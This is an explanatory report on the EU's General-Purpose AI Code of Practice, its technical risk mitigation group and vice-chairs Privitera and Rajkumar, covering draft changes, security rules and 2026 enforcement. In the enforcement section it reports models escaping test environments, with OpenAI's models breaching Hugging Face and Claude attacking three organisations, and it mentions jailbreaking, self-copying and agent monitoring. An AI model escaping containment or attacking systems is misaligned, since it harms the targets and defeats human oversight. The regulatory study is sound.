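# Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chairs for technical risk mitigation in the EU's AI Code of Practice

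## What is the EU's AI Code of Practice, and who drafted it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that developers of AI models can sign to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025. They worked in four groups, supported by the AI Office, the European Commission body that organised the drafting and now oversees the developers. Working Group 3 dealt with technical risk mitigation, meaning practical steps to make the most advanced models less likely to cause large-scale harm and harder to steal. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the group. Its vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, who founded the KIRA Center, an AI policy organisation in Berlin, and Nitarshan Rajkumar,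 a Cambridge doctoral researcher who had helped to set up the UK government's AI Safety Institute.

### The obligations behind the Code

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Under the Act, a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider". Every provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A smaller group of providers has further obligations because their models carry systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable GPAI models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as chemical, biological or nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation, and threats to people's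 fundamental rights.

The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) poses systemic risk. This threshold is a proxy for capability, and the Code's chairs have criticised it. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Under Article 55 of the Act, the provider of such a model must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

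All this takes up less than a page of law. Article 55 contains no list of tests, no level of risk at which a provider has to stop, and no criteria for "adequate" security, so a company training a new model could agree with all of it and still not know what to do. EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, but these take years to write. The drafters described the Code as a possible bridge until those standards exist.

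Signing the Code is optional, but the duties in Article 55 apply either way. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), providers that sign and follow the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other means. But the preamble to the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* stated that following the Code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Commission's fines are for breaches of the Act.

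### Thirteen drafters in four groups

In the summer of 2024, the AI Office invited model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics to join a plenary for the drafting. Independent experts could apply to lead it. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Commission named the chairs and vice-chairs the same day.

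| Working Group | Subject | Chair or co-chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Risk assessment for systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical risk mitigation for systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Governance risk mitigation for systemic risk | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

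Working Group 1 wrote for GPAI providers in general, though most open-source models are exempt from the transparency part. The other three groups wrote only for providers of models with systemic risk, and their work became the Safety and Security Chapter. Roughly, Working Group 2 covered how a company finds and measures a risk, Working Group 3 covered what it then does to the model, and Working Group 4 covered who inside and outside the company checks that it has done so.

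The second draft's 21 Commitments (the Code's word for its top-level promises) were not divided cleanly among the groups. Three came under technical risk mitigation: safety mitigations, security mitigations, and decisions on development and deployment. Four others, including the one requiring each company to write a Framework for managing its risks, did not come under any single group's heading.

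According to the second draft's opening statement, which all thirteen drafters signed, the AI Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and with gender and geographic diversity in mind. They also credited the AI Office with organisational support and legal advice. So the drafters, though required to be financially independent, worked closely with the body that would later enforce the rules their text explains.

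### From consultation to final text

The drafters started from a workshop with model providers and a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. Their first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. The four groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November, the plenary met on 22 November, and written comments were due by 28 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). In those two weeks, 354 submissions came in.

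The second draft followed on 19 December 2024, three weeks after comments on the first had closed. The drafters said they had concentrated on clarifications, missing detail and proportionality, and cautioned that they might not yet have got to the passages they left unchanged. An unchanged Measure (the level of text below a Commitment) may therefore reflect a group's agreement or just a shortage of time. Comments on the second draft were open until 15 January 2025, and a third draft came out on 11 March.

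The Commission first planned to finish the Code in April 2025, and under the Act it should have been ready by 2 May. The final text arrived on 10 July, about ten weeks after that date and 23 days before the GPAI obligations began to apply. By then more than 1,000 stakeholders had contributed.

In its 2024 call for participants, the European Commission described providers as the main addressees of the Code. Besides seats in the plenary, it promised them dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in each drafting round, which other participants did not have. The AI Office promised to keep these discussions transparent, for instance by drawing up minutes and sharing them with plenary participants, but this promise did not extend to publishing them.

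### What a vice-chair did

The 2024 call made chairs and vice-chairs responsible for "synthesising submissions" from the consultation and the plenary. OPI's *Meet the Experts leading the development of the first General-Purpose AI Code* relays a notice of the appointments, which adds that they would lead the discussions and develop and refine the drafts. According to the second draft's opening statement, the chairs and vice-chairs were the drafters and led both the working group meetings and the provider workshops.

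Privitera and Rajkumar's job was to read submissions from hundreds of organisations, run meetings with them, consult the providers separately, and turn the result into text that Bengio and the ten leaders of the other groups could also endorse. Their drafting role is documented, but how the three leaders of Working Group 3 divided the work is unclear, because the Commission described the duties of chairs and vice-chairs together and all thirteen chairs and vice-chairs presented the draft jointly.

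### Adequacy and signatures

The Act required the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, to assess whether the finished Code was adequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission would have written its own common rules. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the Board confirmed that the Code was an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. This is a weaker status than general validity across the EU, which the Act lets the Commission give a code by approving it through an implementing act.

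Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the list of Signatories the Commission published that August. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it had to prove compliance on transparency and copyright another way. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the list either.

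A year later, the European Commission wrote in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that "most of the relevant providers have signed" the Code and are implementing it. OpenAI published an account of how its safety and security work lines up with the Code in July 2026, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. Signatories also meet in a taskforce run by the Commission, and are apparently still working out how to put some of the Code's commitments into practice. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the taskforce's third meeting, where they discussed how companies should forecast when their models will reach more dangerous levels of capability, and whether to combine those forecasts into an industry-wide view.

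### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers over GPAI providers began on 2 August 2026, as planned, even though the EU was postponing other parts of the Act at the time. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring GPAI models they released before 2 August 2025 into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

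The Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission has said it prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use these powers if those are not enough.

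It first used them on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to GPAI providers. Providers whose models carry systemic risk got extra questions on Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Working Group 3 covered model theft, so a Signatory can answer that question by pointing to the security mitigations it promised under the Code, while Meta, which did not sign, has to justify its security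 without relying on the Code.

Attention then turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Asked about the OpenAI case on 11 September, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that models could be recalled in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In the autumn the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response, according to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

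By early December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had opened neither. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the investigations could begin that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

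The legal grounds for a case are uncertain, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Legal experts doubt that the Commission can act on them, although Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment. The Code does apply before release, since Signatories promise to continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. But this promise is voluntary, and a fine would still require a breach of the Act.

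Capacity is also a problem. The AI Office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people in September, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the advocacy group Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain, other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers signed an open letter asking EU leaders to ensure that the Act and the Code are fully enforced. The signers pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including evaluation results and the computing power used.

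## Who are Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar?

Daniel Privitera runs a think tank that lobbied for the AI Act's rules on GPAI models. He was also a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. Nitarshan Rajkumar is a computer scientist who did research at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. He then spent two years in the British government, where he helped set up UK AISI, the state institute that tests advanced AI models.

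### Privitera and the KIRA Center

Little is publicly known about Privitera's training. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), a November 2023 interview, introduced him as a PhD candidate at the University of Oxford and the founder and executive director of KIRA. The subject of the doctorate is not public, and it is unclear whether he finished it. A later speaker biography, AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera*, covers only KIRA, the Code and the International AI Safety Report.

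KIRA, short for Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen (Centre for AI Risks and Impacts), is a non-profit limited company in Berlin. It does research, runs workshops and tries to help policymakers and the public understand advanced AI. Privitera probably founded it around March 2023, when its first financial year began, according to its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024). Two later versions of the entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) and Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), cover the two years in which he worked on the Code.

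| Year | Donations | Named donors | Spending on lobbying | Lobbying staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from March) | €70,000–80,000 | GTR Foundation (€30,000–40,000), Reinhard Wiesemann (€10,000–20,000) | €20,000–30,000 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | €140,000–150,000 | Reinhard Wiesemann (€50,000–60,000), Joel Richard (€40,000–50,000), GTR Foundation (€30,000–40,000) | €40,000–50,000 | 1.2 |
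| 2025 | €170,000–180,000 | GTR Foundation (€110,000–120,000), Reinhard Wiesemann (€30,000–40,000), Mercator Stiftung (€10,000–20,000) | €110,000–120,000 | 2.25 |

These are small sums for an organisation that lobbies a national government. In 2025, about two thirds of the donations came from the GTR Foundation. No AI company is among the named donors, but KIRA only has to name those who give more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the year's total. In 2023 and 2024 it also had some commercial income, which the entries do not break down. It received no public grants above €10,000 and lobbies only on its own behalf. The staff figures count only people who lobby, so KIRA's full size is unclear. The 2026 entry names three lobbyists: Privitera, Philip Fox and Anton Leicht. Leicht had worked for a member of the German parliament until the end of 2022.

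KIRA's first lobbying project was the AI Act. The original proposal dealt with AI built for a single purpose, such as driver assistance. KIRA wanted the law to cover GPAI models too, with binding transparency and evaluation duties for the companies developing the models, not just those using them. In December 2023, negotiators from the EU institutions agreed on a text with such duties, and KIRA then urged the German government to vote for it in the Council, where the member states sit. The register holds only KIRA's own account, so we don't know how much difference its lobbying made.

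Less than a year later, Privitera was helping to draft the Code, which explains how companies could meet those duties. He had already campaigned for them, so he did not come to the job as a neutral technician. This does not conflict with the AI Office's requirement that drafters have no financial interests.

### KIRA's campaign for a German institute

While Privitera was working on the Code, KIRA was trying to persuade Germany to copy UK AISI. On 17 March 2025, six days after the Code's third draft came out, Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, called for a German institute that would spot new AI trends early, advise the federal government on AI and national security, and do technical research on threats that AI makes worse. KIRA sent the article to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and two other ministries.

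Fox and Leicht argued that the EU's AI Office was not enough because it has no mandate for national security. They also argued that companies would more readily trust an institute that only advises them than one that also regulates them. And they did not want Germany to depend on the US or Britain to share what their own institutes discover, especially when the findings mainly concern those countries' national interests.

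They proposed setting up the institute as a state-owned company, which could hire faster than an ordinary public authority. In its register entry, KIRA adds that the institute should be exempt from the rule that stops publicly funded bodies from paying their staff more than federal employees earn. As a guide to the budget, Fox and Leicht cited the roughly €60 million a year that Britain expected to spend on UK AISI.

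The German government launched an AI safety institute in Berlin on 31 August 2026. Its subjects include the reliability of AI systems and how to protect them from attack and misuse, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). KIRA had wanted such an institute for at least a year and a half. So had a group of prominent German AI researchers who signed an open letter, and nothing on record shows whose arguments influenced the government.

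KIRA has since moved on to broader questions of economic and security policy. In September 2025 it sent the government and members of parliament a study on German computing capacity, which recommended faster planning permission for data centres and better IT security in them. Fox, now its European AI policy lead, co-wrote *Europe 2031*, a scenario published in June 2026 in which Europe risks losing its economic and geopolitical weight within a few years. AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026) describes a follow-up published in September 2026, the *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, an action plan for the EU and its member states. Fox also worked on the International AI Safety Report, according to AIDAQ's *Dr Philip Fox*.

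### The International AI Safety Report

The Report surveys the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it carries and how developers can make it safer. The governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned it, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. According to Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, 100 experts contributed. Thirty countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel.

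The panel's job was to advise the chair on the content and promote the findings at home, according to a British government notice, *International AI Safety Report*. Countries nominated both officials and academics. Canada chose its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and Brazil chose a computer science professor from São Paulo. But the independent experts, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the Report's content. Privitera had less freedom on the Code, where the AI Office gave the drafters legal advice and then helped decide whether their text was adequate.

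Bengio chaired the work, and Privitera was lead writer. Sören Mindermann, who has a doctorate in machine learning from Oxford, was scientific lead, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sören Mindermann*. The author list begins with Bengio, Mindermann and Privitera, in that order, followed by the other writers alphabetically. Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues had also written the interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, to which 75 experts contributed.

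Judging by their titles, Bengio had overall responsibility, Mindermann looked after the science, and Privitera turned the experts' contributions into a single text, though the real division of work may have been looser. If Privitera did have that role, it was good preparation for a vice-chair's work on the Code.

Privitera did much of this work for Bengio while also working on the Code, whose first two drafts came out shortly before the Report. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of Working Group 1, also helped write the Report.

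Privitera had a smaller role in the second edition, which came out in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists him as special adviser to the chair during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then as a consultant to the team. Mindermann made the same move, as scientific adviser. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers, so Privitera deserves less credit for the 2026 text than for the first edition. The planning phase coincided with the last months of drafting on the Code, so he was working for Bengio on two projects for nearly the whole ten months.

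### Rajkumar's research

Rajkumar has a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Waterloo and a master's in AI from the University of Montreal. Before he went into government, he was a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco and an AI researcher at Mila, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. His time at Mila is a weaker link to Bengio than Privitera's, because the institute is large and nothing in his biographies suggests that he worked with Bengio there.

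The publications on Nitarshan Rajkumar's Mila alumni page are about governing AI systems rather than building them. "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" catalogues unsolved technical questions for AI policy, and two other papers are about AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision.

"Visibility into AI Agents", which Rajkumar co-wrote, assesses three ways for outsiders to learn where, why, how and by whom an AI agent is being used: giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time, and keeping logs of what they do. Each can be more or less intrusive. The more intrusive versions tend to involve a trade-off, because whoever collects the information gains power over the people using the agents and can threaten their privacy.

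"IDs for AI Systems" develops the first of these ideas. Rajkumar and his co-authors would attach an identifier to a single instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. They compare this to aircraft, where an identifier belongs to one particular Boeing 747 and leads to information about that plane or all planes of its type. Someone dealing with an AI system could use its identifier to check whether it has a safety certificate, and an investigator would know whom to question after an incident. The identifier would also show whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They think identifiers are most worthwhile for systems that can do a lot in the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

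Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of Working Group 4, co-wrote all three papers, and Anka Reuel, the group's other vice-chair, co-wrote "Open Problems". Rajkumar therefore had research ties to the group that wrote the governance part of the Code, as well as the link to Bengio's institute.

### Two years in the British government

Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, a month before the Commission named him vice-chair. He had worked there for two years, most recently as senior policy adviser to the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* quotes his farewell post, in which he described the time as "two years spent creating" the AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Summit and the AI Research Resource.

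Of these, UK AISI matters most for the Code. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023 as the first institute of its kind. According to Fox and Leicht, by March 2025 it had more than 100 staff and was testing leading models before their release. So it was already doing, for a government, some of the work that the Code would ask companies to do or to let others do. Fox and Leicht also thought it had helped make Britain the third most important force in AI policy, after the US and China. The summit was the Bletchley meeting that led to the International AI Safety Report, and UK AISI provided the secretariat for the Report's 2026 edition. The AI Research Resource is a programme of publicly funded supercomputers for AI research.

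According to his Oxford biography, Rajkumar "co-founded" the institute and "co-created" both the summit and the supercomputing programme. When he left, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, wrote that Rajkumar "did an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen", and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, wrote that "few people deserve more credit" for the growth of the British state's capacity in AI over the previous 18 months.

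Neither Hogarth nor Clifford called him a co-founder in those farewell messages, but what they wrote fits the word if it means one of several officials who got the institute started. The word would be misleading if it suggested that he ran the institute, because his post was in the minister's department and Hogarth was the institute's chair. Farewell messages are also a poor guide to who did what, and the two men praised his effort and technical expertise without naming a decision he made or a document he wrote.

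His part in the supercomputing programme is less clear. According to the Oxford biography, he "co-created" it, but SCAI's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* (2025), a contributor's profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, says he "helped establish" it. The second wording is more modest and probably safer to use.

### Since the Code

Privitera was still running KIRA in September 2026. The June register entry lists him as its managing director, and AIDAQ's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) lists him as its CEO for a conference talk on 22 September. The talk was about current trends in the most advanced AI, estimates of when AI might match people across most tasks, and what that could mean for Europe.

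Rajkumar's present position is less certain. The SCAI profile, dated 26 April 2025, describes him as "currently completing his PhD" at Cambridge, and it is unclear whether he has since finished. The Oxford biography describes the doctorate only as research on AI, and neither source gives a topic or a supervisor. The Oxford biography also lists him as a visiting fellow of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. That page is undated, but it uses the name AI Security Institute, which the British government adopted in February 2025, and describes him as a vice-chair in the present tense. It was probably written before the Code was finished that July, so it is not good evidence that he still holds the fellowship.

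## What did Working Group 3 write, and how did it change from draft to draft?

Between November 2024 and July 2025, Working Group 3's rule on whether a company may go ahead with a dangerous model became stricter. The security rules first became more specific, with a named RAND level, and then left more to each company. The safety rules changed least. In every version, companies choose their own techniques and have to show that they are enough.

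| Version | Safety mitigations | Security mitigations | Going ahead with a risky model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Three broad types | Broad types, no set level | After better mitigations or a cost-benefit analysis |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Six examples to consider | RAND SL3 | After better mitigations and any necessary reassessment |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Proportionate and state-of-the-art | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent | After a comparison with criteria set in advance |
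| Final text, July 2025 | Eight examples, and a duty to withstand attacks | The company's own Security Goal, plus a list of measures | Only if the company finds the risks acceptable |

The third draft and the final text have no separate heading for technical risk mitigation, but it is fairly safe to infer that the later versions of these passages are still mainly Working Group 3's work.

### First draft

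Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), companies would sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers of severity. Measure 12 required them to set out in their Frameworks the safety and security mitigations needed for each tier. The mitigations had to keep risk below an "intolerable" level, and companies had to describe how they would reduce it further. They also had to state where no appropriate mitigation existed yet.

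The draft was vague about mitigations. Safety mitigations could be changes to a model's behaviour, safeguards around the model, or tools that help other people protect themselves. Security mitigations had to protect a model's unreleased weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The drafters did not say how strong this protection had to be, and asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply.

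Measure 13 required companies to write a report on each model, with the results of risk assessment before and after mitigation, and to base their decisions on it. Under Measure 14, they had to say in advance when they would stop developing or deploying a model, and when they would withdraw or delete an existing one.

A company that had stopped could start again if it improved its mitigations or presented a cost-benefit analysis. The second option was a large loophole, because a company could have gone ahead with a model that failed its own safety conditions by arguing that the benefits were worth it. It would have had to include the analysis in its report, but the draft had no rule on whose benefits counted or how to weigh them against a small chance of catastrophe.

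### Second draft

The European Commission's second draft, five weeks later, no longer included the cost-benefit route. A company that had stopped could resume only after it had put appropriate mitigations in place and done any reassessment needed to show that the risk was below an unacceptable level. The box in which the drafters explain their changes to this Commitment does not mention the deletion, so their reason is unknown. They still encouraged companies to consider the benefits of releasing a model and the benefits they would lose by restricting it.

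The box does explain two other changes to the rules on going ahead. Respondents had wanted more detail on how companies should decide, so the drafters added a Measure on staged deployment. A company would describe whether and how it would release a model in steps, for example to vetted users first, or in closed form before any open release. The drafters also made clear that companies only had to disclose whether governments or other outsiders would have a say in the decision, and did not need outside approval.

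On safety mitigations, some respondents wanted to know which ones the Code would require. The drafters responded with six that companies should consider:

- filtering the training data
- monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests
- restricting who can use it
- giving other people tools to reduce the risk
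- quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour

They declined to make any of these compulsory. They explained that the field has few techniques known to work, and that a fixed list might become "outdated (or worse, actively counterproductive)". They thought an "outcome-based approach", in which companies commit to mitigations proportionate to the risk, would probably be most effective.

This is a good argument when applied to safety mitigations, because some of them can backfire. According to the final text, for example, training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make that behaviour harder to spot later. However, outcomes are harder to check than techniques. An inspector can see whether a company filters its model's outputs, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on a limit the company sets and on tests it largely designs.

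The drafters were more prescriptive about security, where respondents had also asked for concrete mitigations. They chose a level, RAND SL3, to protect against attacks by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders. They encouraged companies that expected attacks by states to aim for SL4 or above. Under the Measures, companies would keep a register of every device holding the model weights, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, check the backgrounds of staff with access, and have an accredited outside party review their security frequently. In the box, the drafters called the level appropriate and said they expected feedback on it.

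The second draft also introduced numerical performance indicators. Working Group 3's part had only two, both for security, and none for safety mitigations or deployment decisions. The two indicators measured the share of access points to the weights that had the required controls and the share of copies of the weights that had the required protection, and the target for both was 100 percent. Working Group 2's part had many more indicators, such as a target for larger companies to spend 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety research.

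### Third draft

The drafters removed all the indicators in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They said they had "sharpened" the reporting Commitments instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version.

The security Commitment became more demanding. Companies now had to meet "at least" SL3 "or equivalent", which left room for another standard of the same strength. Higher levels, such as SL4 or SL5, which the drafters had only encouraged before, became part of the Commitment itself, with the details left to the Measures. The drafters also widened the definition of an insider to include AI systems, so companies would have to guard against their own models as well as their staff. They specified that training data, training code and insights about algorithms needed protection as well as the weights.

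An example Framework by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has the same minimum of SL3. It also allows development or deployment to proceed only when the risk is acceptable.

The safety Commitment changed little in the third draft. Mitigations had to be proportionate and state-of-the-art, and had to reduce risk to acceptable levels and further "as appropriate". The Commitment on whether to go ahead was itself softer than the second draft's rule. Companies would compare a model's risks with criteria they had set in advance and use the comparison to "inform" their decision. The document with the third draft's Commitments has no boxes explaining individual changes, and its opening statement gives only general aims, such as a simpler structure and more clarity.

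### Final text

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* dropped the softer wording. Under Measure 4.2, Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with no cost-benefit exception. However, each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable and must justify them in its Framework.

Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, keeps the second draft's approach. Its list of examples has grown to eight and now includes techniques for making AI agents safer, such as identifying them. Rajkumar had researched this, though that alone does not show that he proposed the addition. Staged access, which had its own Measure in the second draft, is now just an example. The one new requirement is that mitigations must withstand attempts to get around them, for instance by "jailbreaking" a model (tricking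 it into ignoring its rules) or retraining it to remove its safeguards.

Commitment 6, on security, changed the most. Under Measure 6.1, each Signatory defines its own Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to protect its models against. The Commitment, Appendix 4 and the glossary no longer mention a RAND level. RAND appears only in Measure 7.3, which gives its report on securing model weights as an example of guidance that companies can compare their security with when they report to the AI Office.

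But companies cannot set the goal as low as they like, because it must cover insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the second group as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The second draft had tied SL3 to the same two groups, so much of the old minimum seems to remain, though the SL3 label is gone.

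The final text drops the higher security levels and gives no reason for dropping SL3. A Signatory now has to protect its models against states only if it counts states among its "other expected threat actors", taking into account what its models can do. This is weaker than a named level, because two companies with similar models can reach different conclusions about who might attack them.

Appendix 4 is still quite prescriptive, pairing each security objective with one or more techniques. To prevent unauthorised copying of the weights, for example, a company controls access on every device that stores them and sets up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage. The company can use a different technique if that technique achieves the same objective and the company justifies the choice to the AI Office. The drafters thus extended their preference for outcomes to security, but they included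 a default list of techniques, which they never did for safety.

Many of the techniques come from the second draft, including the device register and the 256-bit encryption. Some have been softened, such as the frequent reviews by an accredited outside party, which are now regular external reviews "as appropriate" for companies whose own expertise is inadequate. Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 also no longer mention insights about algorithms, although a thief could use these to train a rival model. But companies now have to isolate models in sandboxes (closed environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies itself elsewhere.

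### Example: a model reaches a new cyber-offence tier

The Code requires Signatories to set measurable tiers for four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do. For example, a Signatory might set two tiers for cyber offence. At the lower tier, a model can help a skilled attacker work faster. At the higher tier, it can break into a well-defended network on its own.

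During training, a routine test suggests that the company's new model has reached the higher tier. The company can carry on if the mitigations its Framework already describes for that tier are in place and good enough. In judging this, it has to leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may find ways around the safeguards.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it cannot release the model. If it has already released a version with the same problem, it must restrict or withdraw that version as necessary. It must also halt development, except for work that has to continue, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The same duties apply once the company can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable.

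To mitigate the risk, the company might next train the model to refuse requests to attack networks, filter its outputs, and offer it only to vetted security firms at first. It would also have to reconsider its Security Goal, because a model that can break into networks unaided is worth more to a thief. A company that had not expected attacks by states might now have to expect them.

The company then repeats the whole risk assessment. Its evaluators try to defeat the new safeguards, using methods at least as good as those of the people likely to misuse the model. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company has looked for qualified ones and found none, or the model is similar to one already judged safe. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

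Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable with the safety margin included. If it is, the company can proceed; otherwise, it has to repeat the process. It also has to define a new tier above the one the model has reached and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds its current highest tier. The AI Office does not have to approve the release, but it receives a report, normally by the day the model goes on the market, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion.

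### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

The second draft lifted the security measures only when a company openly released or securely deleted the model's weights. In the final text, another company's release can lift them too, because Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

The European Commission's final text does not explain the exemption, but the reason is probably that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The exemption matters a great deal because the best open models now trail the best closed ones by only months. If the gap is six months, today's leading closed model will drop out of Commitment 6 in about that time. A company whose best model is already weaker than the leading open one has no security commitments for it under the Code. In practice, Commitment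 6 covers the newest closed models and stronger ones still in development. If an open model took the lead outright, all existing closed models would be exempt.

The Code also has no test for "inferior". This is a problem because a model could be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing a pathogen, which would make it well worth stealing. When a company wants to treat a new model as no riskier than an older one, the Code requires it to compare them on benchmarks for general capability and for the specific risk, but the security exemption has no such requirement.

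Commitment 5 and the Act's own cybersecurity requirement still apply to an exempt model. A company that relies on the exemption would have to satisfy the AI Office that its security is adequate.

### Objections and the drafters' answers

Measure 13 of the first draft required companies to send the AI Office the same report they used for their own decisions. Respondents found this onerous and thought it would harm internal decision-making. For example, the drafters said, legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research a risk at all. In the European Commission's second draft, they dropped the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind each decision instead. The worry was reasonable, but the change means the AI Office can no longer assume that it is reading what a company's executives read.

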